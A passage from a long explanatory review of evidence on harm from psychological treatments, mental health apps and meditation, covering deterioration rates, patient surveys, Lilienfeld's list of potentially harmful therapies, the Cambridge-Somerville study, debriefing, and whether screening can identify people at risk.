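| Mental health apps | Control groups | 6.7% | Not stated | Odds ratio 0.79 (0.62 to 1.01) | Linardon and colleagues |

The advantage seems smaller for self-guided programmes and apps than for therapy with a therapist. This could be because therapists notice when someone is deteriorating and respond, but the rows also cover different conditions, patients and definitions of getting worse. Hoppen and colleagues also found hints of more harm in group and technology-based treatment than in individual sessions, though there were too few trials to be sure.

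Such comparisons can be unreliable in individual app trials. In *Effects of a Self-Guided Transdiagnostic Smartphone App on Patient Empowerment*, a trial with 1,045 participants, depression got noticeably worse within eight weeks in 7.9% of the app group and 13% of the controls. At follow-up the rates were 9% and 10.1%, but only 40% of the app group and 59% of the controls provided data. The benefit may have faded, or the people who would have shown it may have dropped out.

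Symptom scores also miss some of the harms that an app could cause. In *USleep*, a trial of audio recordings for poor sleepers, ten of 408 people slept reliably worse at the end. Twelve reported lasting negative effects, one of which was coming to rely on the app to fall asleep when they didn't need it. Someone who relies on the app in this way might still score very well on a sleep questionnaire.

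### Patients' own accounts

In the largest survey of patients, Mike Crawford and colleagues asked people in England and Wales whether therapy had left them with lasting bad effects (Jarrett, 2016, *How often does psychotherapy make people feel worse?*). The patients were having outpatient therapy for depression or anxiety in the National Health Service, or had recently finished it. Of the 14,270 who answered the question, 763 (5.3%) agreed "strongly" or "slightly" that it had. People were more likely to report such effects if they didn't know what kind of therapy they had received or felt they had been told too little about it beforehand. People from ethnic and sexual minorities also reported them more often.

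This 5% is close to the deterioration rate in many trials, but the two figures may describe different people, as they did in the mindfulness course for schoolteachers and students. The survey also had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of the 763 got worse because of therapy.

For *Negative effects of psychotherapy* (2021), Strauss, Gawlytta and colleagues screened 5,562 adults across Germany to find people who had been in therapy during the past six years, and interviewed 244 of them by telephone. The interviewers read out 20 possible negative effects and asked whether each had occurred and, if so, whether the treatment was responsible. Of those interviewed, 83.2% had experienced at least one, and 56.6% blamed the therapy for at least one. The most common was the return of unpleasant memories, which 57.8% reported. About two-thirds of those people attributed it to therapy.

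Remembering something painful is often part of therapy, so the 56.6% does not measure how many people were harmed. More worryingly, 13.1% said therapy had worsened their ability to work. Most people still reported benefits, and 67.7% said their depressed mood had improved. In a later replication that Simply Psychology describes, 76% reported some negative effect, but only 2.5% said the effects were long-lasting.

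Smaller studies with similar questionnaires give rates in the same region or higher:

- In *Comparison of Disorder-Specific Group CBT and Generic Group CBT in Treating Adolescents*, a 2026 trial for social anxiety, 65% of those who completed the questionnaire in one group and 62% in the other reported negative effects that they blamed at least partly on treatment. They rated the impact as modest.
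- In *No pain, no gain revisited*, 69% of patients had had at least one negative experience by the middle of treatment, most often feeling overwhelmed by emotions. All of them had also had positive ones.
- In *Negative Effects of a Multimodal Inpatient CBASP Program*, a study of people in hospital with chronic or treatment-resistant depression, 92.3% reported a negative effect. Nearly half (45.2%) had felt dependent on their therapist.

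Most of these effects don't seem to hinder recovery. In *Treatment Without Cost?*, a trial of an internet treatment for depression, the number of negative effects people reported made no difference to how much the treatment helped them. But the questionnaire didn't measure how severe the effects were, so a few serious cases could have gone unnoticed among many trivial ones.

Questionnaires also reveal problems that trial staff never record. In *Personalized Transdiagnostic Cognitive Behavior Therapy With Midtreatment Stepped Care*, a small Swedish study of university students, 16 of the 22 people who filled in the questionnaire reported negative effects that they blamed on the treatment. Three students had quit because of increased stress, but the researchers recorded no adverse events.

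*Few negative effects of psychotherapy in a psychiatric day hospital* found that 19% of former patients said they felt worse than before treatment. Of those, 60% attributed this entirely to other circumstances. The rest, about 8% of all the patients, thought therapy had played some part.

### Protected, harmed or neither

As with meditation courses, a treatment can make some people worse even if it lowers the total number who get worse. With self-guided internet therapy, 58 of every 1,000 people would get worse, compared with 91 without treatment. The difference of 33 is the number of people protected minus the number harmed, and the trials can't measure those two numbers separately. Each of the last three columns in this table shows numbers of protected and harmed people that could explain this difference.

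| What would happen to 1,000 people | Nobody harmed | Some harmed | As many harmed as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get worse with or without treatment | 58 | 38 | 0 |
| Protected: get worse only without treatment | 33 | 53 | 91 |
| Harmed: get worse only with treatment | 0 | 20 | 58 |
| Don't get worse either way | 909 | 889 | 851 |
| **Total worse without treatment** | **91** | **91** | **91** |
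| **Total worse with treatment** | **58** | **58** | **58** |

The last column is far-fetched, because the treatment would have to protect everyone who would otherwise have got worse while harming 58 others. The middle column is quite plausible. A programme might help many listless people become active again, while a smaller number fall behind with the exercises, conclude that they have failed at this too, and get worse.

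The number of people harmed in this way can't exceed the number who got worse during treatment, so a low deterioration rate is more reassuring than a low relative risk. In the trauma trials, about 1% to 2% of people in therapy got worse, so at most 10 to 20 in 1,000 could have been harmed in this way by the end of treatment. For self-guided internet therapy, the limit is 58 in 1,000, even though that treatment also beat its control groups. These limits cover only the people whom researchers measured. They also exclude anyone who would have got worse anyway but got much worse because of the treatment, since that person belongs in the first row of the table.

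Narrowing the range further requires judging individual cases, and few trials have done this. None of the trauma trials that compared therapy with a waiting list gave reasons for deterioration. Hoppen and colleagues describe one exception among the trials that compared two therapies, a study of group treatment for American soldiers by Patricia Resick and colleagues. Resick's team checked symptoms from session to session and found unusually high rates of worsening. They judged that treatment was responsible for 73% of the cases in the trauma-focused groups and 33% in groups that dealt with present problems. They did not attribute any of the deterioration at follow-up to treatment, so the earlier harm had probably passed.

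Such judgments can be wrong. In another trauma trial in the same review, the researchers classed 61% of adverse events in the therapy group as unrelated to treatment. They classed 92% of the control group's events the same way, which means they did not rule out treatment as a cause of the other 8%, even though the controls were not receiving the therapy. Investigators may also be reluctant to blame a therapy they are testing, and in several trials they or their own review boards decided whether it had caused a serious event.

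## Which psychological treatments have harmed people, and why?

The low rates of worsening in most therapy trials are averages over many treatments, so a few treatments could still do more harm than good. The American psychologist Scott Lilienfeld tried to identify such treatments in a provisional list of "potentially harmful therapies".

### Lilienfeld's list

Lilienfeld (2007), in *Psychological Treatments That Cause Harm*, included a treatment if it had harmed clients or people close to them, if the harm outlasted any temporary flare-up of symptoms, and if independent teams had found the same thing. His main list had ten entries:

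- debriefing soon after a traumatic event
- Scared Straight, in which prisoners describe the horrors of prison to young offenders
- facilitated communication, in which a helper supports the hand of a non-speaking person as they type
- attachment therapies such as "rebirthing"
- techniques for recovering memories
- therapy that draws out alternate personalities
- grief counselling for normal bereavement
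- expressive therapies that encourage people to release strong emotion
- boot camps for children with conduct disorder
- DARE, in which police officers teach pupils about drugs

In *Negative Effects From Psychological Treatments*, Barlow (2010) explains that Lilienfeld relied on trials in which treated people unexpectedly did worse than untreated people, and on case reports of sudden, dramatic harm, such as the children who smothered during rebirthing. Barlow accepts case reports only when the link to the treatment is that clear, and regards Lilienfeld's list as a rough first attempt.

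Williams, Botanov and colleagues (2021), in *Potentially harmful therapies*, re-examined the evidence by checking whether trials had reported their statistics correctly, whether the samples were large enough, whether significant results were suspiciously common for samples of that size, and whether the data favoured harm over benefit or no effect. Most of the answers were ambiguous. The team writes in Scientific American's *Some Psychological Interventions Are More Harmful Than Helpful* that fewer than 20% of the statistics came with enough information to verify them.

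The University of Kansas' *Study weighs evidence of psychological treatments deemed 'harmful'* (2021) gives these verdicts:

| Treatment | Verdict on harm | Verdict on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Debriefing after trauma | Likely | None found |
| Scared Straight | Likely | None found |
| DARE | Unlikely | No good evidence |
| Grief counselling | Unlikely | Possible |
| Boot camps | Too little data | Too little data |

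Even for the first two, the team found that the harm could be substantial only when it chose more pessimistically which results to count. The team also complains that most trials compared the treatment with no treatment, which tends to make a treatment look better than it is. This bias is a good reason to doubt a claim of benefit, but it makes a finding of harm more convincing.

Grief counselling probably should not have been on the list. The case against it rested largely on an unpublished 1999 dissertation by Barry Fortner, which used the spread of scores in the treated and untreated groups to estimate how many clients treatment had made worse. In *What has become of grief counseling*, Larson and Hoyt (2007) argued that this estimate had no statistical basis. The reviewers Larson and Hoyt enlisted unanimously called the analysis "fatally flawed", according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

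The method's main flaw was that it ignored chance differences in spread. If two groups of 20 people come from the same population, one group's standard deviation will be at least 1.5 times the other's in about one comparison in twelve. Fortner's method would treat that difference as evidence of deterioration. He later told Larson that his published formula also had a sign error.

Bonanno and Lilienfeld (2008), in *Let's Be Realistic*, conceded that nobody had peer-reviewed the statistic before others cited it, but they objected that Larson and Hoyt didn't say what the reviewers had been told. They also pointed to two studies of grief counselling with social activities, in which clients did worse than controls by an average of 0.35 standard deviations. Their stronger argument is that only about 10% to 15% of bereaved people have extreme or prolonged grief, and that counselling works much better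 for people who seek it than for the bereaved in general. This is a good argument against offering counselling to everyone, but it mostly concerns wasted effort rather than harm.

### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

The best-known example of a well-meant programme that seemed to do harm began in Massachusetts in 1939. Richard Cabot, a Harvard physician, wanted to prevent delinquency by giving boys a steady adult friend. *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019) describes how his staff matched 650 boys aged 5 to 13 into pairs on 142 characteristics and tossed a coin to decide which boy in each pair would get a counsellor. Wartime shortages later cut the sample to 253 pairs. The counsellors visited about twice a month for an average of five and a half years, tutoring the boys, taking them on trips, sending some to summer camp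 and advising their families. The other boys got no special help. Barlow notes that the counsellors had no formal training in therapy and were told to do whatever they thought best.

Follow-ups in 1948 and 1956 found no effect on crime. The criminologist Joan McCord then traced the men when they were in their forties. Northeastern University's *Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study* reports that the treated men did not do better on any outcome and did worse on several. They were more likely to have symptoms of alcoholism, signs of mental illness, and stress-related disorders such as high blood pressure, and to have died before 35. Among men who had committed a crime, the treated men were more likely to have committed another.

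The crime result is weaker than it looks because counselling could have changed which boys committed a first crime, so the treated and untreated offenders may no longer have been alike. Staff also departed slightly from the coin toss by putting brothers in the same group. But none of the differences favoured the treated men, as some should have if they were all due to chance.

Welsh and colleagues looked again at deaths 72 years after the programme ended. By then, 91% of the treated men and 85% of the controls were known to have died. Eighteen treated men and 14 controls had died before age 40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Over the whole period, the treated men's death rate was an estimated 18% higher, with an interval from 2% lower to 41% higher. Welsh and colleagues conclude that the earlier harm did not persist, but the interval still allows a moderate increase, so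 it would be safer to say that they could not confirm that it persisted. They studied only deaths, so their results do not change McCord's findings on drinking and mental illness.

McCord thought the most likely cause was that troubled boys taught one another bad habits. She found the harm concentrated among boys who had gone to summer camp more than once. But the counsellors chose who went to camp, and may have picked the boys who were already doing worst. McCord also wondered whether boys had come to depend on their counsellors and expect a level of help that they didn't get later, but nobody could test that decades afterwards.

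### Debriefing after trauma

In psychological debriefing, a counsellor meets people within days of a frightening event and takes them through what happened, what they thought and what they felt. Talking early was supposed to prevent post-traumatic stress.

Mayou, Ehlers and Hobbs randomly assigned people in hospital after road accidents to receive a single debriefing session or none. On average, the session made no difference at four months. The researchers then considered patients with few early symptoms, who perhaps needed no help, separately from those with many. According to Barlow, debriefing made no difference to patients with low initial scores, but those with high scores were considerably worse off with it than without it, both at four months and at three years. Without debriefing, most of the high scorers' distress faded by itself.

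Splitting participants into subgroups after a disappointing overall result is somewhat suspect, because researchers who try enough splits will eventually find a difference by chance. This split is more credible than most because earlier findings had already suggested that people with high scores were the ones at risk, and the difference was still there three years later. However, the groups were small.

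A trial with burn patients by Bisson, Jenkins and colleagues (1997) also found that debriefed patients were more likely to have post-traumatic stress disorder 13 months later (26%, compared with 9% of controls). But the debriefed patients had started with worse burns and higher distress, which could explain some of the difference.

The Cochrane review by Rose, Bisson and colleagues (2002) covered 15 trials of single-session debriefing. It found no evidence that debriefing prevents post-traumatic stress and recommended ending compulsory debriefing. There is therefore a strong case that debriefing doesn't help, but the evidence that it harms people comes from only a few trials. Defenders add that the method was designed for groups of firefighters and paramedics, and that trials with individual accident victims don't test this use. That is a fair point, but it doesn't justify employers requiring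 anyone to attend.

### Therapy to recover memories

In the 1980s and 1990s, some therapists believed that depression, eating disorders and other problems often came from forgotten childhood abuse. They used hypnosis, guided imagery, dream interpretation and repeated questioning to bring the memories back. Many clients came to remember abuse, and some cut off or sued their parents.

No ethics committee would let researchers randomly assign people to this treatment, so the evidence comes from other kinds of studies. In *The Formation of False Memories* (1995), Loftus and Pickrell gave 24 people short accounts of events from their childhood. A relative supplied the true events, and the researchers added an invented one about getting lost in a shopping mall. About a quarter of the participants came to remember the invented event at least in part. Scoboria, Wade and colleagues (2017) applied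 the same criteria to transcripts from eight such experiments and classed about 30% of the reports as false memories.

These experiments show that suggestion from a trusted source can create memories of events that never happened. They don't show that any particular memory of abuse is false, and people sometimes forget real abuse and remember it later without prompting. The experiments could overstate the danger, because getting lost is far more ordinary than abuse. They could just as easily understate it, because therapists worked with their clients for months, while the experiments used a few short interviews.

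There is much less evidence on what happened to the clients. Loftus (1997) describes a review of 30 compensation claims in Washington State from people who had recovered memories in therapy. Three had been suicidal before the memories emerged, and 20 were afterwards. Twenty-five had jobs before therapy, but only three were still employed after three years of therapy. These outcomes may not be typical, because people who claim compensation are likely to be doing badly. The review also had no comparison group, and real memories of abuse could also make someone suicidal.

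### Lessons for whole schools

Universal programmes give every pupil in a class the same lessons. They reach children who would never ask for help, but also children who don't need it or would rather not discuss their feelings at school.

MYRIAD, the largest trial of mindfulness in schools, involved more than 8,000 pupils, mostly aged 11 to 13, in 84 British secondary schools. Kuyken, Ball and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned schools to add ten mindfulness lessons or continue their usual social and emotional teaching. A year later, pupils in the mindfulness schools had no lower risk of depression and no better behaviour or wellbeing than pupils in the other schools.

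Montero-Marin, Allwood and colleagues (2022) looked separately at pupils who were at risk of mental health problems at the start. Those who had mindfulness lessons ended up with slightly worse depression and wellbeing scores than similar pupils in the other schools. The differences were too small to matter much to an individual pupil, but they still count against the programme because at-risk pupils had the most to gain.

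The WISE Teens programme taught Australian teenagers skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, such as managing emotions and handling conflict, over eight weeks. In a study of more than 1,000 pupils, Harvey, White and colleagues (2023) compared those who took the course with those who had ordinary lessons. Straight after the course, the WISE Teens pupils reported more depression and anxiety and worse relationships with their parents. Most differences faded within months, but relationships with parents were still worse at the last follow-up.

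Some of this could be because the pupils became more aware of their emotions after eight weeks of learning to name them. That would explain a rise in anxiety scores better than it would explain a lasting change in how pupils get on with their parents. Dialectical behaviour therapy was developed for people with severe difficulties who have chosen treatment and get individual support. The pupils did not have such difficulties or get that support, and most had not asked for the lessons.

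### How treatment might do harm

The trials randomly assigned people to whole programmes, so they can show that a programme did harm but not how. The table separates what researchers have tested from what they have inferred.

| Possible mechanism | Where it may have operated | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | Recovered-memory therapy | Tested: experiments create false memories of mild events |
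| Dwelling on distress | Debriefing, school lessons | Tested for short-term mood; inferred for these programmes |
| Interrupting natural recovery | Debriefing | Inferred from the patients who recovered without it |
| Bad influence of peers | Summer camps in Cambridge-Somerville | Inferred from which boys did worst |
| Dependence on the helper | Cambridge-Somerville, long therapies | Inferred, mainly from clients' accounts |
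| Treating people who did not seek help | Grief counselling, school lessons | Inferred from comparisons between studies |

Susan Nolen-Hoeksema and others tested the effects of dwelling on distress in laboratory experiments. When people who were already low spent eight minutes thinking about their feelings and what these might mean, their mood got worse. The same task had little effect on people who weren't low, and distraction improved the low group's mood. These findings would fit the MYRIAD result if at-risk pupils used the lessons to brood, but mindfulness teachers specifically try to prevent brooding, and nobody has shown that brooding caused the worse scores.

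Debriefing may harm people by interrupting their recovery or by making them dwell on their distress, and the two explanations are hard to separate. Most people get over a frightening event within weeks, by talking to friends when they feel like it and thinking about other things when they don't. A counsellor who takes them through every detail on the second day may interrupt that process. They might also come to expect symptoms because of the session. A trial could test these ideas by comparing sessions that differ only in how much detail people go into or what they are told to expect.

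Barlow describes dismantling studies, in which researchers test a treatment with and without one of its parts. These studies found that adding breathing exercises and relaxation may make exposure therapy less effective for people with panic disorder who avoid public places. One explanation is that people who concentrate on calming down never learn that panic passes by itself.

In the debriefing research and in MYRIAD, the people with more symptoms at the start were the ones who did worse. The grief research alone might suggest that treatment is risky only for people who are coping, but these results suggest that it can also be risky for people in distress, so a particular treatment isn't necessarily suitable for someone just because they need help.

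### What clients say went wrong

Most of these cases involve unusual treatments. In ordinary therapy, clients complain more about the therapist and how the therapy was run. *Negative experiences in psychotherapy from clients' perspective* (2023) combined 51 interview and written-response studies covering 1,267 clients, all about individual, face-to-face therapy, and sorted 936 statements into 21 categories. The percentages below are shares of studies in which a complaint came up, so they don't show how many clients had it.

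The most common complaint, in 65% of studies, was that the method didn't suit the client. Clients found therapy too rigid or directive in ten studies. In 15, mostly of psychoanalytic therapy, they wanted more structure but their therapists stayed silent. Some clients felt devalued by their therapist in 56% of studies, and some felt misunderstood in 37%. In 27% of studies, clients described therapists who used them for the therapist's own benefit, and in five studies this involved sexual behaviour.

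Some relationships between therapist and client also failed without either behaving badly. Some clients felt their therapist was distant, or that the two had got stuck in a pattern neither could change. In half of the studies, clients had trouble with the end of therapy. Some felt abandoned, and one feared being unable to "fly without my therapist". Dependence of this sort may be a harm, or it may be ordinary sadness at losing someone helpful, and researchers can't tell which from interviews held soon after the last session.

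Clients often kept all this from the therapist. Some assumed the expert must know best, and in 13 studies clients blamed themselves when therapy failed.

### Is the discomfort worth it?

Many therapists would reply that good therapy is often painful, and the history of exposure therapy partly supports them. Barlow recalls that in the 1960s supervisors warned trainees never to provoke more than mild anxiety, because both psychoanalysts and behaviourists thought intense emotion was dangerous. Researchers found that this assumption was wrong when they tried stronger exposure with severely phobic patients.

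Some discomfort is harmless, but that doesn't mean discomfort in general is a good sign. *No pain, no gain revisited* tested whether it is, using Dutch outpatients with mild to moderate problems. After four sessions, patients listed their positive and negative experiences, and the researchers compared these with distress scores at the end of treatment. Of the 130 patients who enrolled, 80 provided usable data throughout.

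Negative experiences did not predict a better outcome, so the study does not support the idea that patients need them to improve. The researchers also report that negative experiences did not predict a worse outcome, but this is less certain. They write that the two were uncorrelated, but their table shows a statistically significant correlation of 0.25 between negative experiences and greater distress at the end.

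The link disappeared only after the researchers adjusted for relationship status and positive experiences as well as initial distress, which reduced the standardised coefficient to 0.06. The published correlations imply that adjusting for initial distress alone would leave a borderline link, with a coefficient of about 0.17. Adjusting for positive experiences is questionable. If a bad session makes a patient feel less understood, and feeling less understood slows recovery, the adjustment removes part of the harm the study was meant to detect.

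The paper also cites a pilot study of 50 inpatients with chronic depression, in which those who remembered getting temporarily worse during treatment were less likely to recover fully. But in the prolonged-exposure study that Baer and colleagues cite, patients who got temporarily worse benefited as much as the others. The results may differ because exposure therapists provoke a specific fear for a specific reason and can check whether it subsides. Feeling worse is a poorer sign when the therapist can't explain why it is happening.

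The Dutch study provides little evidence about serious harm. Only one of the 80 patients got reliably worse, people at acute risk of suicide were not eligible, and 47 of those who enrolled didn't complete all the questionnaires. Some of them may have left because therapy was going badly.

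## Who is most at risk, and can they be identified beforehand?

Debriefing seems to be riskier for people who start with more symptoms. If meditation is too, a teacher or an app could ask a few questions first and offer those people something else. But screening would help only if the warning signs appear before people start meditating, and if they predict harm from meditation rather than distress that would have happened anyway.

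### Risk factors measured before the practice

*Childhood trauma and subclinical PTSD symptoms predict adverse effects and worse outcomes* (Canby, Cosby and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on trauma. It reanalyses two trials of mindfulness courses for people with current symptoms of depression. Britton and colleagues' 44-item interviews came from the larger trial, which had 104 people. Before the course began, participants answered questions about childhood abuse and neglect. These answers also relied on memory, but a bad experience on the course could not have biased them.

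Emotional abuse was the most consistent predictor of bad effects. Each extra point on a 0-to-4 scale nearly tripled the odds of a bad effect that lasted more than a day (odds ratio 2.88, interval 1.47 to 6.36), with a similar result for effects lasting over a month. People with some symptoms of post-traumatic stress, but too few for a diagnosis, had nearly five times the odds of a bad effect lasting more than a day (4.76, interval 1.13 to 19.31). People who had experienced more childhood sexual abuse were more likely to drop out.

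The intervals are wide because only 77 people had usable data on lasting effects, and only 11 of them had an effect that lasted more than a day. The team also tested eight measures of trauma against three durations. About one of these 24 tests would be significant by chance, but six were, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

It is harder to say whether meditation was responsible, because everyone in that trial meditated. In the smaller trial, which had 52 people and a waiting list, people with more childhood trauma had worse changes in depression whether they took the course or waited. The trial was too small to show whether trauma mattered more for those who took the course. Trauma may therefore predict a harder few months whether or not a person meditates. Some of the interviews, however, suggest that the exercises themselves caused distress. A 59-year-old woman with a history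 of sexual abuse felt trapped while meditating with her attention on her hands, and had to stop.

A history of childhood trauma can also predict greater benefit. Canby and colleagues cite three earlier trials of mindfulness-based cognitive therapy for people who had recovered from depression. In all three, the therapy did more to prevent relapse in people with more childhood trauma. A teacher who turned away everyone with such a history would exclude some of the people who could benefit most.

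In the two Healthy Minds studies, participants filled in questionnaires before they opened the app. The table gives the odds ratio for more frequent adverse experiences with each increase of one standard deviation in a questionnaire score.

| Measured beforehand | Students, two weeks | Adults, four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1.70 (1.31 to 2.24) | 1.54 (1.10 to 2.18) |
| Depression | 2.40 (1.78 to 3.33) | 1.41 (1.01 to 1.99) |
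| Anxiety | 2.13 (1.61 to 2.87) | 1.15 (0.82 to 1.62) |
| Doubts about and obstacles to meditating | 1.23 (0.95 to 1.60) | 1.47 (1.05 to 2.09) |

Only loneliness was a significant predictor in both studies. Among the adults, depression fell just short of significance once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Beloborodova and colleagues suggest that people rely on one another to cope with threat, so someone who is alone has less help when a meditation goes badly. Several of the students said talking to friends, family or a therapist had helped them. But lonely people may also have more bad days whether or not they use an app.

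Loneliness did not predict worsening symptoms in either study, but the more anxious people were at the start, the less likely their anxiety was to worsen (odds ratios of 0.46 and 0.62). Very anxious people have less room to score worse on a questionnaire, and many would have returned towards their usual state anyway. So an anxious student could count as high-risk on one measure of harm and low-risk on another.

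### Risk factors reported at the same time as the harm

*Incidence and Predictors of Meditation-Related Unusual Experiences and Adverse Effects* surveyed 886 American meditators. Those with more psychological distress, psychoticism (traits linked to psychosis) or unusual beliefs reported more unusual experiences and adverse effects, as did those who had been on a retreat. The survey measured these factors at the same time as the effects, so it is unclear which caused which. Someone frightened by meditation would score high on distress afterwards. Meditation can also produce unusual beliefs, as the Brown interviews showed, so these beliefs could be either a result of meditation or a warning sign.

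Retreat attendance is a more convincing risk factor because many of the severe case reports involve retreats, though some people may go because they are already struggling. Goldberg and colleagues' national survey also linked adverse effects to childhood trauma, but participants were recalling both the bad experiences and the trauma, often many years later.

### Should a diagnosis rule someone out?

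Guidelines for mindfulness-based stress reduction list suicidality, psychosis that medication doesn't control, post-traumatic stress disorder and social anxiety as reasons to exclude someone, along with major depression if it interferes with taking part. The US Veterans Health Administration has few such restrictions. Burgess, Calvert and colleagues (2024), in *Do mindfulness interventions cause harm?*, argue against blanket exclusions, using a trial of veterans with chronic pain. They randomly assigned 811 people to a group mindfulness course, a self-paced course with three phone calls, or usual care. Of the 708 who answered a survey after ten weeks, 61% had a psychiatric diagnosis. All three groups got the same checklist of symptoms that might have increased since the study began.

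| Symptom that increased | Group course | Self-paced course | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiousness, with a diagnosis | 15% | 14% | 36% |
| Anxiousness, without one | 6% | 5% | 13% |
| Disturbing memories, with a diagnosis | 5% | 8% | 17% |
| Disturbing memories, without one | 2% | 4% | 7% |

In all three groups (two mindfulness courses and usual care), people with a diagnosis were two to three times as likely to report these problems as people without one. But people with a diagnosis did much better on the courses than with usual care. If the trial had included only the two courses, a diagnosis would have looked like a risk factor for harm from mindfulness. On these figures, if the group course turned away 100 people with a diagnosis, about 21 more of them would report increased anxiousness than if it had admitted them.

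Participants knew which group they were in, and those on the courses may have wanted to give a good report. The lower survey response rate in the self-paced group (82%, against 93% in usual care) can't explain the result. If half of the missing people in the self-paced group had become more anxious, its overall rate would rise from 11% to about 18%, well below the 27% in usual care.

The trial's more important limit is that staff checked medical records and turned away 407 of 1,945 otherwise eligible people, for reasons such as uncontrolled psychosis, high suicide risk, severe depression or poorly controlled bipolar disorder. The guided meditations lasted ten minutes at most, and the videos included instructions for easing distress or stopping. The trial is good evidence for admitting reasonably stable people with a diagnosis to a gentle course, but it provides no evidence about the people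 who were turned away.

**Psychosis.** *Systematic review of the safety of mindfulness-based interventions for psychosis* (O'Brien-Venus, Ellett and colleagues, 2024) covered 39 studies with 2,684 participants. The mindfulness groups had about 14 fewer hospital admissions per 100 people than the control groups (interval 5 to 23), and fewer people used crisis services. Deaths, adverse events and worsening symptoms did not differ significantly. None of the 39 studies reported on side effects of the therapy, so the abstract's statement that side effects did not differ can't mean much. In another meta-analysis, *Mindfulness-based interventions for non-affective psychosis*, 20 of the trials neither checked whether participants were suited to mindfulness nor reported any adverse events.

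The practice in these programmes is also much milder than on a retreat. Solomonova and colleagues note that the meditations last about ten minutes and that participants don't have to practise at home, so the benefits may come mainly from other parts of the treatment. Baer and colleagues describe a programme whose teachers kept talking during the exercises to avoid long silences in which participants might become absorbed in their symptoms. A ten-day silent retreat offers none of this protection. A history of psychosis is therefore a strong reason to avoid such a retreat, but it doesn't justify refusing someone a ten-minute guided meditation in a clinic.

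**Bipolar disorder.** In *Adverse or therapeutic*, Hanssen and colleagues monitored patients with bipolar disorder weekly during a course of mindfulness-based cognitive therapy. Of the 58 who returned questionnaires, 29 reported an adverse effect. Seven of those reports had another explanation, such as a broken leg, which left 22 patients (38%). Of the 19 patients whose interviews the team analysed in depth, 11 came to see the experience as part of getting better and 8 saw it as purely negative.

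The team judged none of the effects serious. By the rule of three, finding no serious effects among 58 people is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. The team had no questionnaires from another 14 patients, who never started or dropped out. Three of them left because of mania or depression, and one of these episodes began after the course had started. One patient who had reported adverse effects died by suicide five months after the course, and the ethics committee considered the death unrelated.

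Patients who had adverse effects were more anxious before the course than those who didn't, and this was the only clear difference between the groups. Four of those with adverse effects had panic disorder, compared with one of the others. Several panicked when they focused on their breathing, and some found it helpful to focus on their feet instead. So for an anxious person, changing the exercise may be a better first step than leaving the course.

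**Suicide risk.** Interian, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the Occurrence and Clinical Impact of Difficult Experiences*, studied 50 people at high risk of suicide who took an adapted mindfulness course. Staff noted that nine of them (18%) had difficulty during practice, mostly anxiety or hallucinations. Over the next year, these nine were not significantly more likely than the rest to have a suicidal event (hazard ratio 0.62). But the confidence interval runs from 0.14 to 2.71, so their risk could have been anywhere from a seventh of the others' risk to nearly three times as high.

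None of the nine attempted suicide, and there were five attempts among the other 41. If five different people made those attempts and the nine had the same risk as the other 41, there would be about a 31% chance of seeing no attempts among the nine. The comparison also can't show whether mindfulness raises or lowers the risk of suicide, since all 50 took the course. They had professional support that a suicidal person alone with an app does not have. In the trial they came from, *Mindfulness-Based Cognitive Therapy for Preventing Suicide in Military Veterans* (2021), most people joined during a hospital stay related to suicide, and the course began with two individual sessions that emphasised safety planning.

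### What a risk score can predict

Because single risk factors are weak predictors, Simonsson and colleagues tried combining dozens of them. *Adverse Experiences in Brief Meditation Practices* used what 5,049 people reported about themselves before they spent a few minutes meditating or browsing the internet. The best model was a form of regression that shrinks the weight of unhelpful predictors towards zero. The researchers built it on nine-tenths of the data, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every tenth.

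They measured the model's performance with the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen person who had a distressing experience than to a randomly chosen person who didn't. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The model scored 0.73 for a distressing experience and 0.67 for a worse mood, which count as "acceptable" and "poor" on the paper's own scale.

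To screen people with such a score, someone has to choose a cut-off. Suppose that the cut-off catches 68% of the people who would have a distressing experience (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 65% of those who wouldn't (its specificity). These two values are illustrative and don't come from the trial, but they are realistic for a model with an area of 0.73. In the trial, 4.1% of people had a distressing experience, so among 10,000 people the results would be:

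| | Distressing experience | No distressing experience | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 279 | 3,357 | 3,636 |
| Not flagged | 131 | 6,233 | 6,364 |
| **Total** | **410** | **9,590** | **10,000** |

Of the 3,636 people flagged, 279, or about 8 in 100, would have had a distressing experience. An app that turned away everyone flagged would lose more than a third of its users and still miss about a third of the cases.

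A stricter cut-off doesn't solve this. If the risk scores follow bell curves, a cut-off that wrongly flags only 5% of people would catch about 22% of the cases, and about 16 of every 100 people flagged would have had a distressing experience. The problem is worse for rarer outcomes. If an outcome affects one person in 1,000, only about one in 500 people flagged by the original cut-off would go on to have it.

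Simonsson and colleagues fitted the model to everyone in the trial, including the people who browsed the internet, so it predicts who will feel distressed during either short task, not who is harmed by meditation. They have not yet tested it on a new group of people. Its strongest predictors included anxiety, depression, low mood, being transgender, being Black and having experienced discrimination. An app that used the model's score to turn people away would reject them partly because of their race or gender identity.

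*Personalized Prediction of Response to Smartphone-Delivered Meditation Training* takes a more useful approach for someone deciding whether to meditate. Its model estimates how much better or worse a person would do with a meditation app than without it, based on a trial that included both. It predicted some benefit from the app for most people, but little difference or a worse outcome for others. However, the model predicts changes in distress over the whole trial, not a sudden crisis.

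### Using what is known

Screening can identify people who need professional help first, such as those who are manic, actively psychotic or at high risk of suicide. It can also steer people with a known vulnerability towards shorter sessions, a trained teacher or a different exercise. The reason for doing this is mostly caution, since trials have usually excluded such people, but the burden is small. If someone became psychotic on one retreat, that alone is enough reason to advise them against going on another.

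Screening can't identify most of the people who will have a bad experience, and broad rules exclude far too many people. In Canby and colleagues' larger trial, 95% of participants reported at least some childhood abuse or neglect, so a rule against any such history would have excluded almost everyone. They recommend asking about trauma and monitoring participants who report it closely, but think that making every course suitable for trauma survivors would probably do more good than screening them out.

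Turning people away can also be risky, because they may do worse without the course, as the veterans with a diagnosis did.

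## What have trials of AI wellbeing tools found about harm?

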